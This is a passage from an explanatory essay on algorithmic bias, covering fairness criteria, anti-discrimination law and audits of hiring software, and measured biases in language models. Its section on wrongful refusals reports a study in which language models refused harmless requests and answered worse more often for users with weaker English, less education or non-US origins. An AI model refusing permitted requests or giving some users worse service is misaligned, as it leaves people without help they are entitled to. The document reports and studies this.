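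The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two more arguments relevant to the coin example. David Gray Grant points out that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so a reliable borrower in a poor neighborhood may struggle to show that she is reliable. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developer could improve it without unreasonably harming predictions for others. Many real borrowers and defendants could make these complaints, but the people in room B could not, because the labels already contain everything anyone could know. The coin example therefore does little to answer either argument.

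Hu criticizes calibration, the one criterion that Hedden does not reject. Its supporters say that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone, but each person belongs to many groups at once. Hu imagines people who all receive a risk score of 8 out of 10, with equal numbers in each cell of this table. The figures show how many of them have the outcome.

| People with a score of 8 | Men | Women |
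|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The scores are calibrated by race and by age, because the average is 80% for Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds. They are not calibrated by sex, because the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a white woman aged 20. Her risk is 80% based on her race or her age, 67.5% based on her sex, and 70% based on all three together. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such figures the reference class problem. More data would allow finer groups, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group, because the people a predictor was wrong about can always be defined as a group.

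Scores can be perfectly calibrated by race and still correspond to different outcome rates for Black and white people of the same sex. In Hu's table, among men with a score of 8, the outcome occurs for 90% of Black men and 95% of white men. Among women with that score, it occurs for 70% of Black women and 65% of white women.

Calibration is still useful. If a score means one thing for Black people and another for white people, the tool has a definite fault that its developer can often fix. But the makers of a tool should say which groups they checked, and shouldn't claim that its scores mean the same for everyone. COMPAS, for example, was roughly calibrated by race but overstated women's risk relative to men's.

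Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that calibration is necessary either, arguing that people don't think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring entails unfair bias. That is plausible if an interviewer's marks predict performance a little better for some candidates than others, but much less so if they consistently understate how well women will do, which most people would readily call bias.

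The health software was calibrated for costs but badly miscalibrated for illness, so even someone who accepts Hedden's whole argument still has to choose the right target for prediction.

### Theories of justice behind claims of bias

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues that the leading definitions of wrongful algorithmic bias presuppose egalitarianism, the view that inequality is bad in itself. Many reasonable people hold other theories. Sufficientarians, for example, care whether everyone has enough, and libertarians care whether anyone used force or fraud. When activists or the writers of official guidelines call an algorithm biased, they are demanding that others change it. The article argues that such a demand is authoritarian when it rests on a theory that others can reasonably reject.

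The main example is a program that looks for a serious eye disease caused by diabetes. Trained staff detect 90% of cases. The program detects 97% in ethnic group M and 100% in everyone else. An egalitarian must say there is something wrong with using it, because it creates an inequality. A sufficientarian may see nothing wrong, since group M now gets better care than the accepted standard. If the program detected only 89% of cases in group M, supporters of all these theories could agree that using it for everyone was wrong.

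A second version adds past injustice, in which discrimination at work has left many members of Group M in insecure jobs and unable to take time off for screening. As a result, the group makes up only 7.3% of the patients referred to specialists, though it includes at least 20% of diabetics. The program lowers the group's share of referrals to 7.1%, even though it raises the number of members referred by about 8%. The article argues that reasonable people can think doctors would do nothing wrong by using the program, since a diagnostic tool is not meant to solve discrimination at work.

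The proposed alternative is to call an algorithm biased against a group only if it meets three conditions:

- It is less accurate for that group.
- Using it violates even the most permissive reasonable theory of justice.
- Nobody could reasonably deny that its users are failing in their responsibilities.

The eye-disease case is persuasive because withdrawing the program would leave more people in group M with undetected disease. This is close to the objection to levelling down. But the general argument has serious problems.

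Some public standard is unavoidable. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program has to decide how many missed cases are acceptable, and a regulator that sets no limit in effect accepts the developer's. The most permissive theory is not a neutral choice, since the people the algorithm harms could reasonably reject it too.

Under this argument, critics also have to meet a stricter standard than those they criticize. A welfare office that investigates claimants has far more power over them than a campaigner has over the office. If it is authoritarian to make demands that others can reasonably reject, the office should have to justify its investigations to claimants by the same standard.

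Finally, the first condition rules out many complaints before anyone considers whether the system is just. The benefits tool is equally accurate for both groups, so under this definition no distribution of its mistakes could make it biased. Critics of an image generator that draws only male doctors would need some measure of accuracy before they could call it biased.

### What members of the public prefer

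In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) tested which fairness criterion best matches the public's judgments. They showed people recruited online the predictions of pairs of hypothetical algorithms, asked which was more discriminatory, and inferred the best-matching criterion from each person's answers. For most people this was demographic parity, both for predicting reoffending and for predicting the risk of skin cancer, even when the researchers explained the alternatives. Experts, by contrast, widely reject demographic parity as a condition of fairness, as Hedden notes.

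*An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (Harrison, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 502 online workers about bail decisions. Each participant compared two models that equalized different properties across races, each leaving another property unequal. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but no preference was overwhelming, and some people strongly preferred each side of every trade-off.

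The two studies asked different questions, so their results don't conflict. Participants in both judged hypothetical systems that would never affect them. People who face a real investigation may answer differently, or may reject all the options, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did. A majority's preference also can't settle what is fair to a minority harmed by the system's mistakes. The studies are most useful as a warning that the measure an agency prefers may not match what the public understands by "unbiased".

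### Features of the decision

Hedden's distinction between predictions and decisions helps in choosing between the conceptions. Calibration is a sensible first check on a score that different people will use for different purposes. Once a decision depends on the score, it also matters who is harmed by mistakes. The table gives rough guidance on which conception suits which decisions.

| Feature | Favors representation | Favors equal performance | Favors well-distributed error |
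|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the labels | No right answer exists, or there is evidence that discrimination distorted the records | The records measure the ideal target well | The records are sound, or their known faults leave the relevant error rate intact |
| Benefit or burden | An opportunity or public visibility | A service that everyone uses, such as speech recognition | A burden, such as an investigation |
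| Which error hurts whom | The harm comes from the overall pattern more than from individual mistakes | All mistakes do similar harm to the user | One kind of mistake is much worse, or hurts somebody else |
| Scarcity | A fixed number of places | Better service for one person takes nothing from another | Mistakes do harm however many places there are |
| Past exclusion | It kept the group out of the pool or made its members look unqualified | It left the group out of the training data | It left the group less able to absorb a mistake |

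These features can favor different conceptions, as in the health program. Its places are scarce and valuable, which favors representation, but equal selection rates would have harmed Black patients because they were sicker. It was better to compare patients with equal needs.

Which group has the stronger complaint can depend on whether the outcome is a benefit or a burden, even when the error rates are the same. Suppose Broward County had used COMPAS to decide which defendants to offer help with housing and jobs. A false negative would then deny help to someone who was going to reoffend. COMPAS missed a larger share of white reoffenders than of Black reoffenders, so white defendants would have had the stronger complaint.

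Scarcity matters because an unequal pattern may do no harm when there is enough for everyone. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) gives two examples of sorting by surname. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order but had not hired enough teachers. Pupils whose names began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. Stinson also supervised a university exam in a hall for students at the end of the alphabet. Almost all of the roughly 80 students whose names began with Z were Asian, but their hall was as good as the others, so the sorting did them no harm.

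Past exclusion is the hardest feature to deal with. A bank's algorithm might approve fewer loans for an ethnic minority only because its members have lower incomes and fewer assets after years of discrimination. The algorithm may predict repayment equally well for everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hellman thinks the bank still has a moral reason not to compound the earlier injustice, though other reasons can outweigh it. For example, a loan somebody can't repay may leave them worse off.

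Hedden suggests that the best remedy may lie outside the algorithm. He compares the problem to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poorer drivers. A city can keep the charge and cut taxes for people on low incomes, which reduces both traffic and inequality. But this only works if someone cuts the taxes. A bank cannot do that, and a loan applicant it rejects today does not benefit from a reform that has not been passed.

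## Which conceptions do laws and official audits use?

US employment law tests for bias mainly by comparing how often different groups are selected, which is a form of representation. The audits that New York City requires for hiring software do the same. The EU AI Act requires representative data and adequate accuracy. Colorado's new AI law doesn't rely on any of the three conceptions, and none of these rules requires a system's mistakes to fall evenly across groups.

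### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination and covers disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. A rejected applicant must first show that a hiring practice has an adverse impact on a protected group. The employer's reasons and any less discriminatory alternative matter only after that. In *Algorithmic fairness*, Demirchyan (2025) observes that the first step compares selection rates and so applies demographic parity.

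Federal agencies set out a rule of thumb for this step in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). They generally treat a selection rate "less than four-fifths" of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The comparison is called an impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

Suppose hiring software picks 120 of 400 men and 44 of 200 women for interviews. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.22 / 0.30 = 0.73, which is below four-fifths. Picking four more women would raise the ratio to exactly 0.80.

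Because the rule uses a ratio, it allows a larger percentage-point gap when an employer selects a larger share of applicants. Selection rates of 1% and 0.7% fail, although they differ by only 0.3 percentage points. Rates of 100% and 80% pass, although the employer rejects a fifth of one group and nobody from the other. The guidelines partly allow for this, because a gap that passes the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant.

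Demirchyan thinks demographic parity is often the wrong test. Men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that predicted equal rates for both would be unfair to women. A diagnostic tool should find more disease in a group that has more of it. These objections are weaker against Title VII, because it lets employers justify unequal rates. They are stronger against several state and federal AI bills Demirchyan reviewed, which would have banned unjustified differences in impact without explaining how to measure a difference or what would justify one.

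### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that substantially helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. According to *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders*, a 2023 presentation by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer must complete a "bias audit" within the year before using such a tool and must notify candidates. The employer must also publish the results, which include "adverse impact ratios" (DCI Consulting, *NYC Local Law 144*).

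The researchers behind *Null Compliance* (2024) prefer the term "disparate impact audit", because the audits measure only that kind of bias, and only by race and gender. The audits do not report error rates. In this invented example, the software has a perfect impact ratio of 1.0:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 50 |
| Selected applicants | 100 | 50 |
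| Selected applicants who are qualified | 90 | 10 |
| Selection rate | 25% | 25% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 60% |

The software rejects four in five qualified women, and an audit under Local Law 144 would not reveal it. This limitation is understandable, because employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed.

The audits can also miss unequal selection. If a tool gives scores instead of making selections, the city's rules require the auditor to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 50, and 45 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.11.

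Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied with the law, but anyone who sues it under Title VII could use that ratio as evidence.

Few employers seem to publish anything. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software helps enough with decisions to be covered. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may select groups at similar rates, or employers with worse results may have decided the law didn't apply to them.

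The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller criticized how the department handled complaints and found mistakes in its compliance reviews. The department had found one case of noncompliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day. But better enforcement would only produce more impact ratios, so the software in the table would still pass.

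### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Their training and testing datasets must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors", according to the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 10* page.

This requirement applies the representation conception to data. The article partly settles which reference population to use, because the data must suit the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. A population census is therefore the wrong reference for a tool used only on benefit claimants. The word "sufficiently" leaves open whether a small group needs more than its proportionate share. A system can also meet the requirement and still work badly for some groups, as the experiments with balanced face recognition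 data showed.

Article 10 also requires providers to look for biases in their data that could lead to discrimination prohibited under EU law, and to take "appropriate measures" against them. This requirement might cover unequal error rates as well as unequal representation, but the article doesn't specify a metric for bias or set a limit on it.

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, but does not require equal performance across groups. A provider whose system performed like Microsoft's original gender classifier in *Gender Shades* could declare 94% accuracy and argue that this was appropriate, despite the much higher error rate for darker-skinned women. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the system's performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate", according to the Commission's *Article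 13* page. A buyer who gets these figures can compare the groups, but the provider does not have to close any gap.

The only direct mention of bias in Article 15 concerns feedback loops in systems that keep learning after they go into use. For example, a system might send more police to a district, learn from the extra arrests they make there, and then send even more police.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Stand-alone systems for uses such as hiring and credit now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of 2 August 2026, the National Law Review reports. The deadline for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's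 *Article 15* page.

The duties apply to a system already on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterward, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A résumé screener that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years.

The same amendment makes it easier to look for bias by adding Article 4a, which lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do this. But developers and users may not pass the data to anyone else, so journalists investigating a tool like Amsterdam's would probably still have to send their code to officials. The article creates no duty to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk.

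### Colorado's law of 2026

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, and the state replaced it in May. The replacement drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

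The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as employment, housing, lending and public benefits. An organization must tell people that it uses an automated tool to help make decisions about them. If the decision goes against someone, the organization has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The person can then correct wrong personal data and ask for "meaningful human review", which the organization must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the tool and must not simply default to its output.

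These rights belong to individuals, and the law does not require anyone to compare groups. A lender's software could wrongly refuse twice as many reliable borrowers in one group as in another, and the lender would comply by sending each refused borrower a proper explanation. The right to correct data doesn't extend to predictions or scores, so a borrower can correct a wrong income figure but not a low score based on accurate figures.

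However, complying with the new law is no defense against a claim under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws. The new law confirms that both the developer of a tool and the organization using it can be liable for discrimination, and that courts should divide the blame between them. An explanation of a refusal may be how an applicant first learns that software was involved, although one refusal isn't enough to show a pattern of discrimination.

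Colorado's law would largely not apply to several of the systems in the disputes above. It excludes technology for fraud prevention, which would probably cover a tool like Amsterdam's. Even without that exclusion, an applicant who was needlessly investigated and then received the full benefit might have no right to an explanation, because nobody denied or reduced the payment. Colorado hospitals are also exempt from most of the law. A hospital that used the health software that predicted costs would have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technology, but would not have to explain why the software did not select them.

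Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new rights, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. Draft rules from October 2026 keep the January start date, but the attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objects that this promise is not binding and asks for at least 12 more months. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a lawsuit by xAI might delay the law. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the start date. California's rules on automated decisions take effect the same day.

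### The federal turn against disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. It set a policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible, and directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, moved to close its pending cases based only on disparate impact. That December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal funds.

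The order argues that disparate-impact liability treats any difference in outcomes as a sign of discrimination, even if nobody intended to discriminate and everyone had the same opportunity. It says employers then have to consider race and balance their workforces to avoid lawsuits, and that this conflicts with treating people as individuals and hiring on merit. In a December 2025 order, the administration made a related argument about AI, that Colorado's 2024 law might force AI models to produce false results.

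Supporters of disparate-impact liability reply that employers rarely admit to discriminating and that a neutral-looking rule can exclude people for no good reason. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established the doctrine, the company required a high school diploma for jobs that people without one were already doing well. Supporters add that an employer can defend a practice it really needs.

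The government is right that a selection-rate test can push an employer toward quotas, particularly if fighting a lawsuit costs more than changing its selection rates. But Title VII already bans employers from adjusting test scores or cut-offs by race or sex, so the separate thresholds in Hardt, Price and Srebro's lending study would be illegal in a hiring test.

The case for looking only at intent is especially weak for software. An investigator looking for intent would probably have found nothing wrong with the health software that predicted costs, because its developer had an ordinary business reason to predict them.

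Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal that law, so private lawsuits can continue without the agencies. In May 2025, for example, a federal judge let job applicants aged 40 and over proceed together against the software company Workday. They sued under a separate age discrimination law, claiming that Workday's screening tools had a disparate impact on them. The main loss is that individuals now have to find the evidence and pay for the case themselves.

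In July 2025 a further order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, used "bias" in another sense, to mean ideological slant. It told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". One of its examples is an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, as Google's Gemini had done. A model could meet this standard and still work badly for speakers of some dialects, so calling it unbiased under the order doesn't show how it treats different groups.

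### Passing an audit by choosing the test

If a rule doesn't specify the measure, a developer can choose one that its system passes. Demirchyan warns that developers can "cherry pick" a definition of fairness, and that critics can equally pick one the system fails. The benefits office, for example, could publish only its tool's equal accuracy and equal false positive shares. Even the impact ratio depends on which outcome is counted. In the first hiring example, the software selected 30% of men and 22% of women, a ratio of 0.73. It rejected 70% of men and 78% of women, and the ratio of those rates is 0.90, which looks closer to equal.

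An audit's result also depends on how it groups people. Suppose 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 white men and 100 white women apply, and a tool selects 10 Black men, 20 Black women, 20 white men and 10 white women. It selects 15% of each race and 15% of each sex, but Black men and white women are only half as likely to be selected as the others. Local Law 144 requires figures for combinations of race and sex, which would show this gap, but it does not require figures for age or disability.

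A developer can also get a good result by luck. A developer who builds many models and keeps the one with the best fairness result on a particular sample, even with no intention to deceive, may find that the result doesn't hold for other people. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) call this *D-hacking*, short for discrimination-hacking, after "p-hacking", in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that looks significant.

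For example, suppose a developer builds five versions of a hiring tool, all of which would select 30% of men and 22% of women in the long run. The developer tests each version on a different sample of 100 men and 100 women. Each has slightly more than a one-in-three chance of reaching an impact ratio of 0.8, so the chance that at least one does is about 90%. The developer can then submit that version and truthfully report that it passed. A company searching for a less discriminatory alternative could also choose a version that scored well only by chance.

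Black, Gillis and Hall recommend that regulators specify how to measure and reduce bias robustly, instead of just requiring companies to test for it. A regulator could make developers commit to the measure, groups and threshold before seeing any results, test the final model on new people, and disclose how many versions they tried.

Demirchyan would have legislators assign a definition of fairness to each kind of algorithm. That would stop developers from picking whichever definition suits them, but it would encourage them to improve the chosen measure at the expense of the others, as happened in Amsterdam. Where the ground truth is known, a regulator could instead require the counts of true and false positives and negatives for each group. Anyone could then calculate all of the measures, including any the developer would prefer to leave out.

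## How do the three conceptions apply to language models?

Regulators can ask for counts of right and wrong outputs only if someone can tell which outputs are right. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write text that nobody can mark as right or wrong. For example, a bedtime story has no correct hero, and a job advert can be good in many ways.

A single language model also does many tasks. It may screen job applicants for one customer and write children's stories for another, and how it treats women in one task is weak evidence of how it treats them in the other. Anyone who claims that a language model is biased therefore has to name the task.

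### Who appears in generated text

Critics can count the people a language model invents, as they count the people in generated pictures. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of workers in 41 US occupations, and compared more than 1.5 million profiles with US labor statistics. Most of the models gave nearly everyone in an occupation the same gender, and in the typical occupation DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender.

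The models didn't always choose the stereotypical gender. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, they chose the opposite of the real majority, usually by filling a mostly male job with women. Women are 23% of US chefs but were 59% to 100% of the chefs the models invented. Three of the four models also typically gave men and women in the same job identical salaries, which matches an ideal of equal pay but not the real statistics, where the median gap was $7,592 in men's favor.

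Across all four models, Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 percentage points and Asian workers by 12, while Black workers were underrepresented by 9 and white workers by 31. The figure for white workers is probably too high, because US statistics also count most Hispanic workers as white, whereas the models gave more than one racial label to fewer than 1% of people. When a model labels a cook only "Hispanic", the white share falls, even if US statistics would count the same cook as white too. This difference in labeling explains little of the shortfall in Black workers, because far fewer Hispanic workers also count as Black.

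Newer models can depart even further from the workforce's actual proportions. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, to each invent a US chief executive 30 times. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the invented executives were women. Women are 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of the US population, so the models overrepresented them relative to either reference. The choice of reference mattered more for race, religion and sexual orientation. Switching from population shares to equal shares changed the models' scores by about 0.3 on average on a 0-to-1 scale, improving some and worsening others.

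Zheng and colleagues argue that the default reference population should be that of the place named in the prompt. An invented executive isn't a sample from real executives, so using the workforce as the reference needs a separate reason, such as simulating a workforce. This argument is persuasive for fiction. But a company that invents customers to design a product for truck drivers has such a reason, and it might type the same prompt as a novelist.

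Recent models do not always overrepresent women. In *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026), six models completed 23,800 short stories about a talking bear, cat or other animal of unstated gender. The models called the animal "he" in 40.6% of the stories and "she" in 2.2%. In the rest, they used "it" or "they" or avoided pronouns. In an earlier survey with a nearly identical prompt, people wrote "he" 39.9% of the time and "she" 13.4%. Of the animals given a gender, about 5% were female in the models' stories, compared with 25% in people's.

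Finkley and colleagues argue that developers who try to avoid bias through neutral language may erase female characters. The figures fit this explanation, because the models used "he" about as often as people did and "she" far less. But the researchers didn't observe how the developers trained the models, so the cause remains a guess.

### Who gets good answers

Under the equal performance conception, an unbiased language model helps people equally well however they write. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) compares answers to the same questions in several languages. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. Another language model graded the answers and might have given lower scores to any text in Hindi, so the researchers translated some answers in both directions. English answers translated into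 Hindi still scored better than Hindi answers translated into English, so grader bias against Hindi did not explain the difference.

People who write to a model in imperfect English also get worse answers. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests that people had sent chatbots in Chinese and used a model to translate them into English of varying quality. They tested 34 downloadable models on a sample of 5,000 English versions. When a request scored one point higher on a four-point scale for a single quality, such as spelling or vocabulary, the answer scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. Answers from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. A writer two points weaker on three of these qualities would therefore get answers 0.24 to 0.84 points worse, a larger loss than from using a model a tenth of the size.

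Part of this gap may not be bias. One of the qualities, "content", is how fully the request develops its ideas, and anyone who makes a vague request should expect a worse answer. But spelling and punctuation mattered too, and mistakes in them usually leave the meaning clear.

The measured gap in accuracy between dialects depends heavily on which questions are counted. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) rewrote multiple-choice questions in six varieties of English. On one set of general questions, GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, answered 71.5% correctly in standard American English and 69.2% in African American English, a drop of 2.3 points. Pan and colleagues put more weight on a second comparison, which counts only the questions the model got right in standard English and gives a drop of 7.7 points.

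The second method exaggerates the gap because it counts answers that changed from right to wrong but not those that changed from wrong to right. The smaller Gemma 2B got about 34% of the questions right in both varieties, yet by this method it appears to lose 15.6 points.

For some tasks it's unclear what good performance would be. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested models on 100 excerpts from real conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, was the best at recognizing features of African American English but used the fewest of them when it continued the conversation. A speaker of the dialect might find a reply in standard English cold, or might find an imitation of the dialect insulting.

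### Wrongful refusals and false accusations

Some of a language model's mistakes can be counted. Refusing a harmless request is a false positive, so auditors can compare how often a model refuses harmless requests from different groups. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested three models, varying the users' English proficiency, education and country of origin. Undesirable behavior, including refusals and inaccurate answers, was more common for users with weaker English, less education or origins outside the United States. Those models are now old, so the result is a reason to test current models but not evidence of how they behave.

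False accusations can also fall unevenly across groups. Suppose a university uses a language model to detect essays written by AI. Of 1,000 students who wrote their own essays, 800 are native English speakers and 200 are not. The detector wrongly accuses 8 of the native speakers (1%) and 12 of the others (6%). It classifies 98% of the students correctly, but the non-native speakers, a fifth of the group, receive 60% of the false accusations. To measure this disparity, the university needs essays it knows students wrote themselves, such as those from supervised exams.

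A model that removes abusive posts is harder to check because people disagree about which posts are harmless, and therefore about which removals are false positives. A word that is abusive from a stranger may be friendly between members of the same group. If outsiders label the test posts, they may count mistaken removals of that group's posts as correct.

### The name-swap test

Researchers often avoid needing a ground truth by giving a model two copies of a document that differ only in names or pronouns. If the answers differ by more than the model's random variation, the name or pronoun must be the cause. Economists had long tested employers this way with invented résumés.

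*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran the test on 14 models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants for real US job adverts. The applicants in each pair were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. A second test, on 13 of the models, compared 48,048 pairs of men and women. The table shows the gaps for six of the models, in percentage points.

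| Model | Release | White rate minus Black rate | Men's rate minus women's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

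GPT-3.5-turbo favored white and male applicants. None of the later models did so significantly, and most favored Black and female applicants. Gao and colleagues think developers' efforts to align later models with human values caused the reversal. That's plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not compare training methods.

Most of these gaps are small by legal standards. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 91% of applicants, so its impact ratio was about 0.98, well above the legal rule of thumb of four-fifths. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only about 25% and accepted women more often, which gives men a ratio of roughly 0.8, close to that threshold.

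A study of salary estimates found the opposite. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made female and male versions of 2,484 résumés for each of six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated salaries for them, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

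Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini. It was more likely to invite women to interview, yet it estimated that men would earn $899 more on average. An employer that tested only the invitations would miss the difference in the pay estimates.

The salary study, however, changed the applicant's description as well as the name. The female versions used words such as "understanding", and the male versions used words such as "technical". In a follow-up with 300 résumés and identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimates of three of four models in the recruiter role, but of only one of four in the expert role. Much of the original gap therefore came from the descriptions.

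An average gap of zero can also hide many changed decisions. GPT-5.4-mini invited only the white applicant in 871 pairs and only the Black applicant in 904. These nearly cancel out, but the answers differed in 7% of all pairs. Some of these differences may be random, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) allowed for this by running every prompt twice. Across nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models, it found that swapping names changed the evaluation of the applicant more than it changed the facts reported, with no consistent advantage for any group. An applicant who loses an interview because of their name has a serious complaint, even if someone in another group loses one just as arbitrarily.

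The name-swap test, which changes only the name on a job application, measures different treatment and fits none of the three conceptions exactly. If a model invites Emily but not Lakisha, at least one answer is probably wrong, but the test doesn't show which, so it can't measure accuracy or error rates. The gap in invitations resembles a departure from demographic parity, but demographic parity concerns real applicants, and the test compares identical ones. A model that ignores names completely would show no gap on the test, yet it might still invite fewer women from a real applicant pool because it marks down career breaks.

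A model can also pass a test that compares two versions of a résumé by treating both badly. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) adds a control résumé with no name. One Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant lower with either a male or a female name than with no name. Comparing only the two named versions could have missed this. *Beyond the Name* (2026) investigates two other problems: the text of a résumé may reveal someone's background even after the name is removed, and a model that must choose between two résumés may prefer whichever comes first.

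### When groups should get different answers

A name-swap test assumes that the right answer is the same for both groups. That is reasonable for most résumés but wrong for some questions. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clothes shop that bans headwear at work. US law may require an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap, so a model that treats the two alike gives bad legal advice. Google's Gemini made a similar mistake when it drew racially mixed German soldiers of 1943.

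Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded ignoring group differences. They wrote eight new sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups. In the other half, the right answer is that there is no relevant difference. They then calculate two scores:

- Difference awareness = *C* / 1,000, where *C* is the number of correct answers in the first half.
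- Contextual awareness = *C* / (*C* + *W*), where *W* is the number of times the model wrongly distinguishes between the groups in the second half.

Suppose a model gets 700 questions right in the first half and wrongly sees a difference in 200 questions in the second. It scores 0.70 for difference awareness and 700 / 900 = 0.78 for contextual awareness. A model that always saw a difference and always picked the correct group would score 1 on the first measure but only 0.5 on the second. (Contextual awareness has a blind spot, because it ignores cases in the first half where the model picks the wrong group.)

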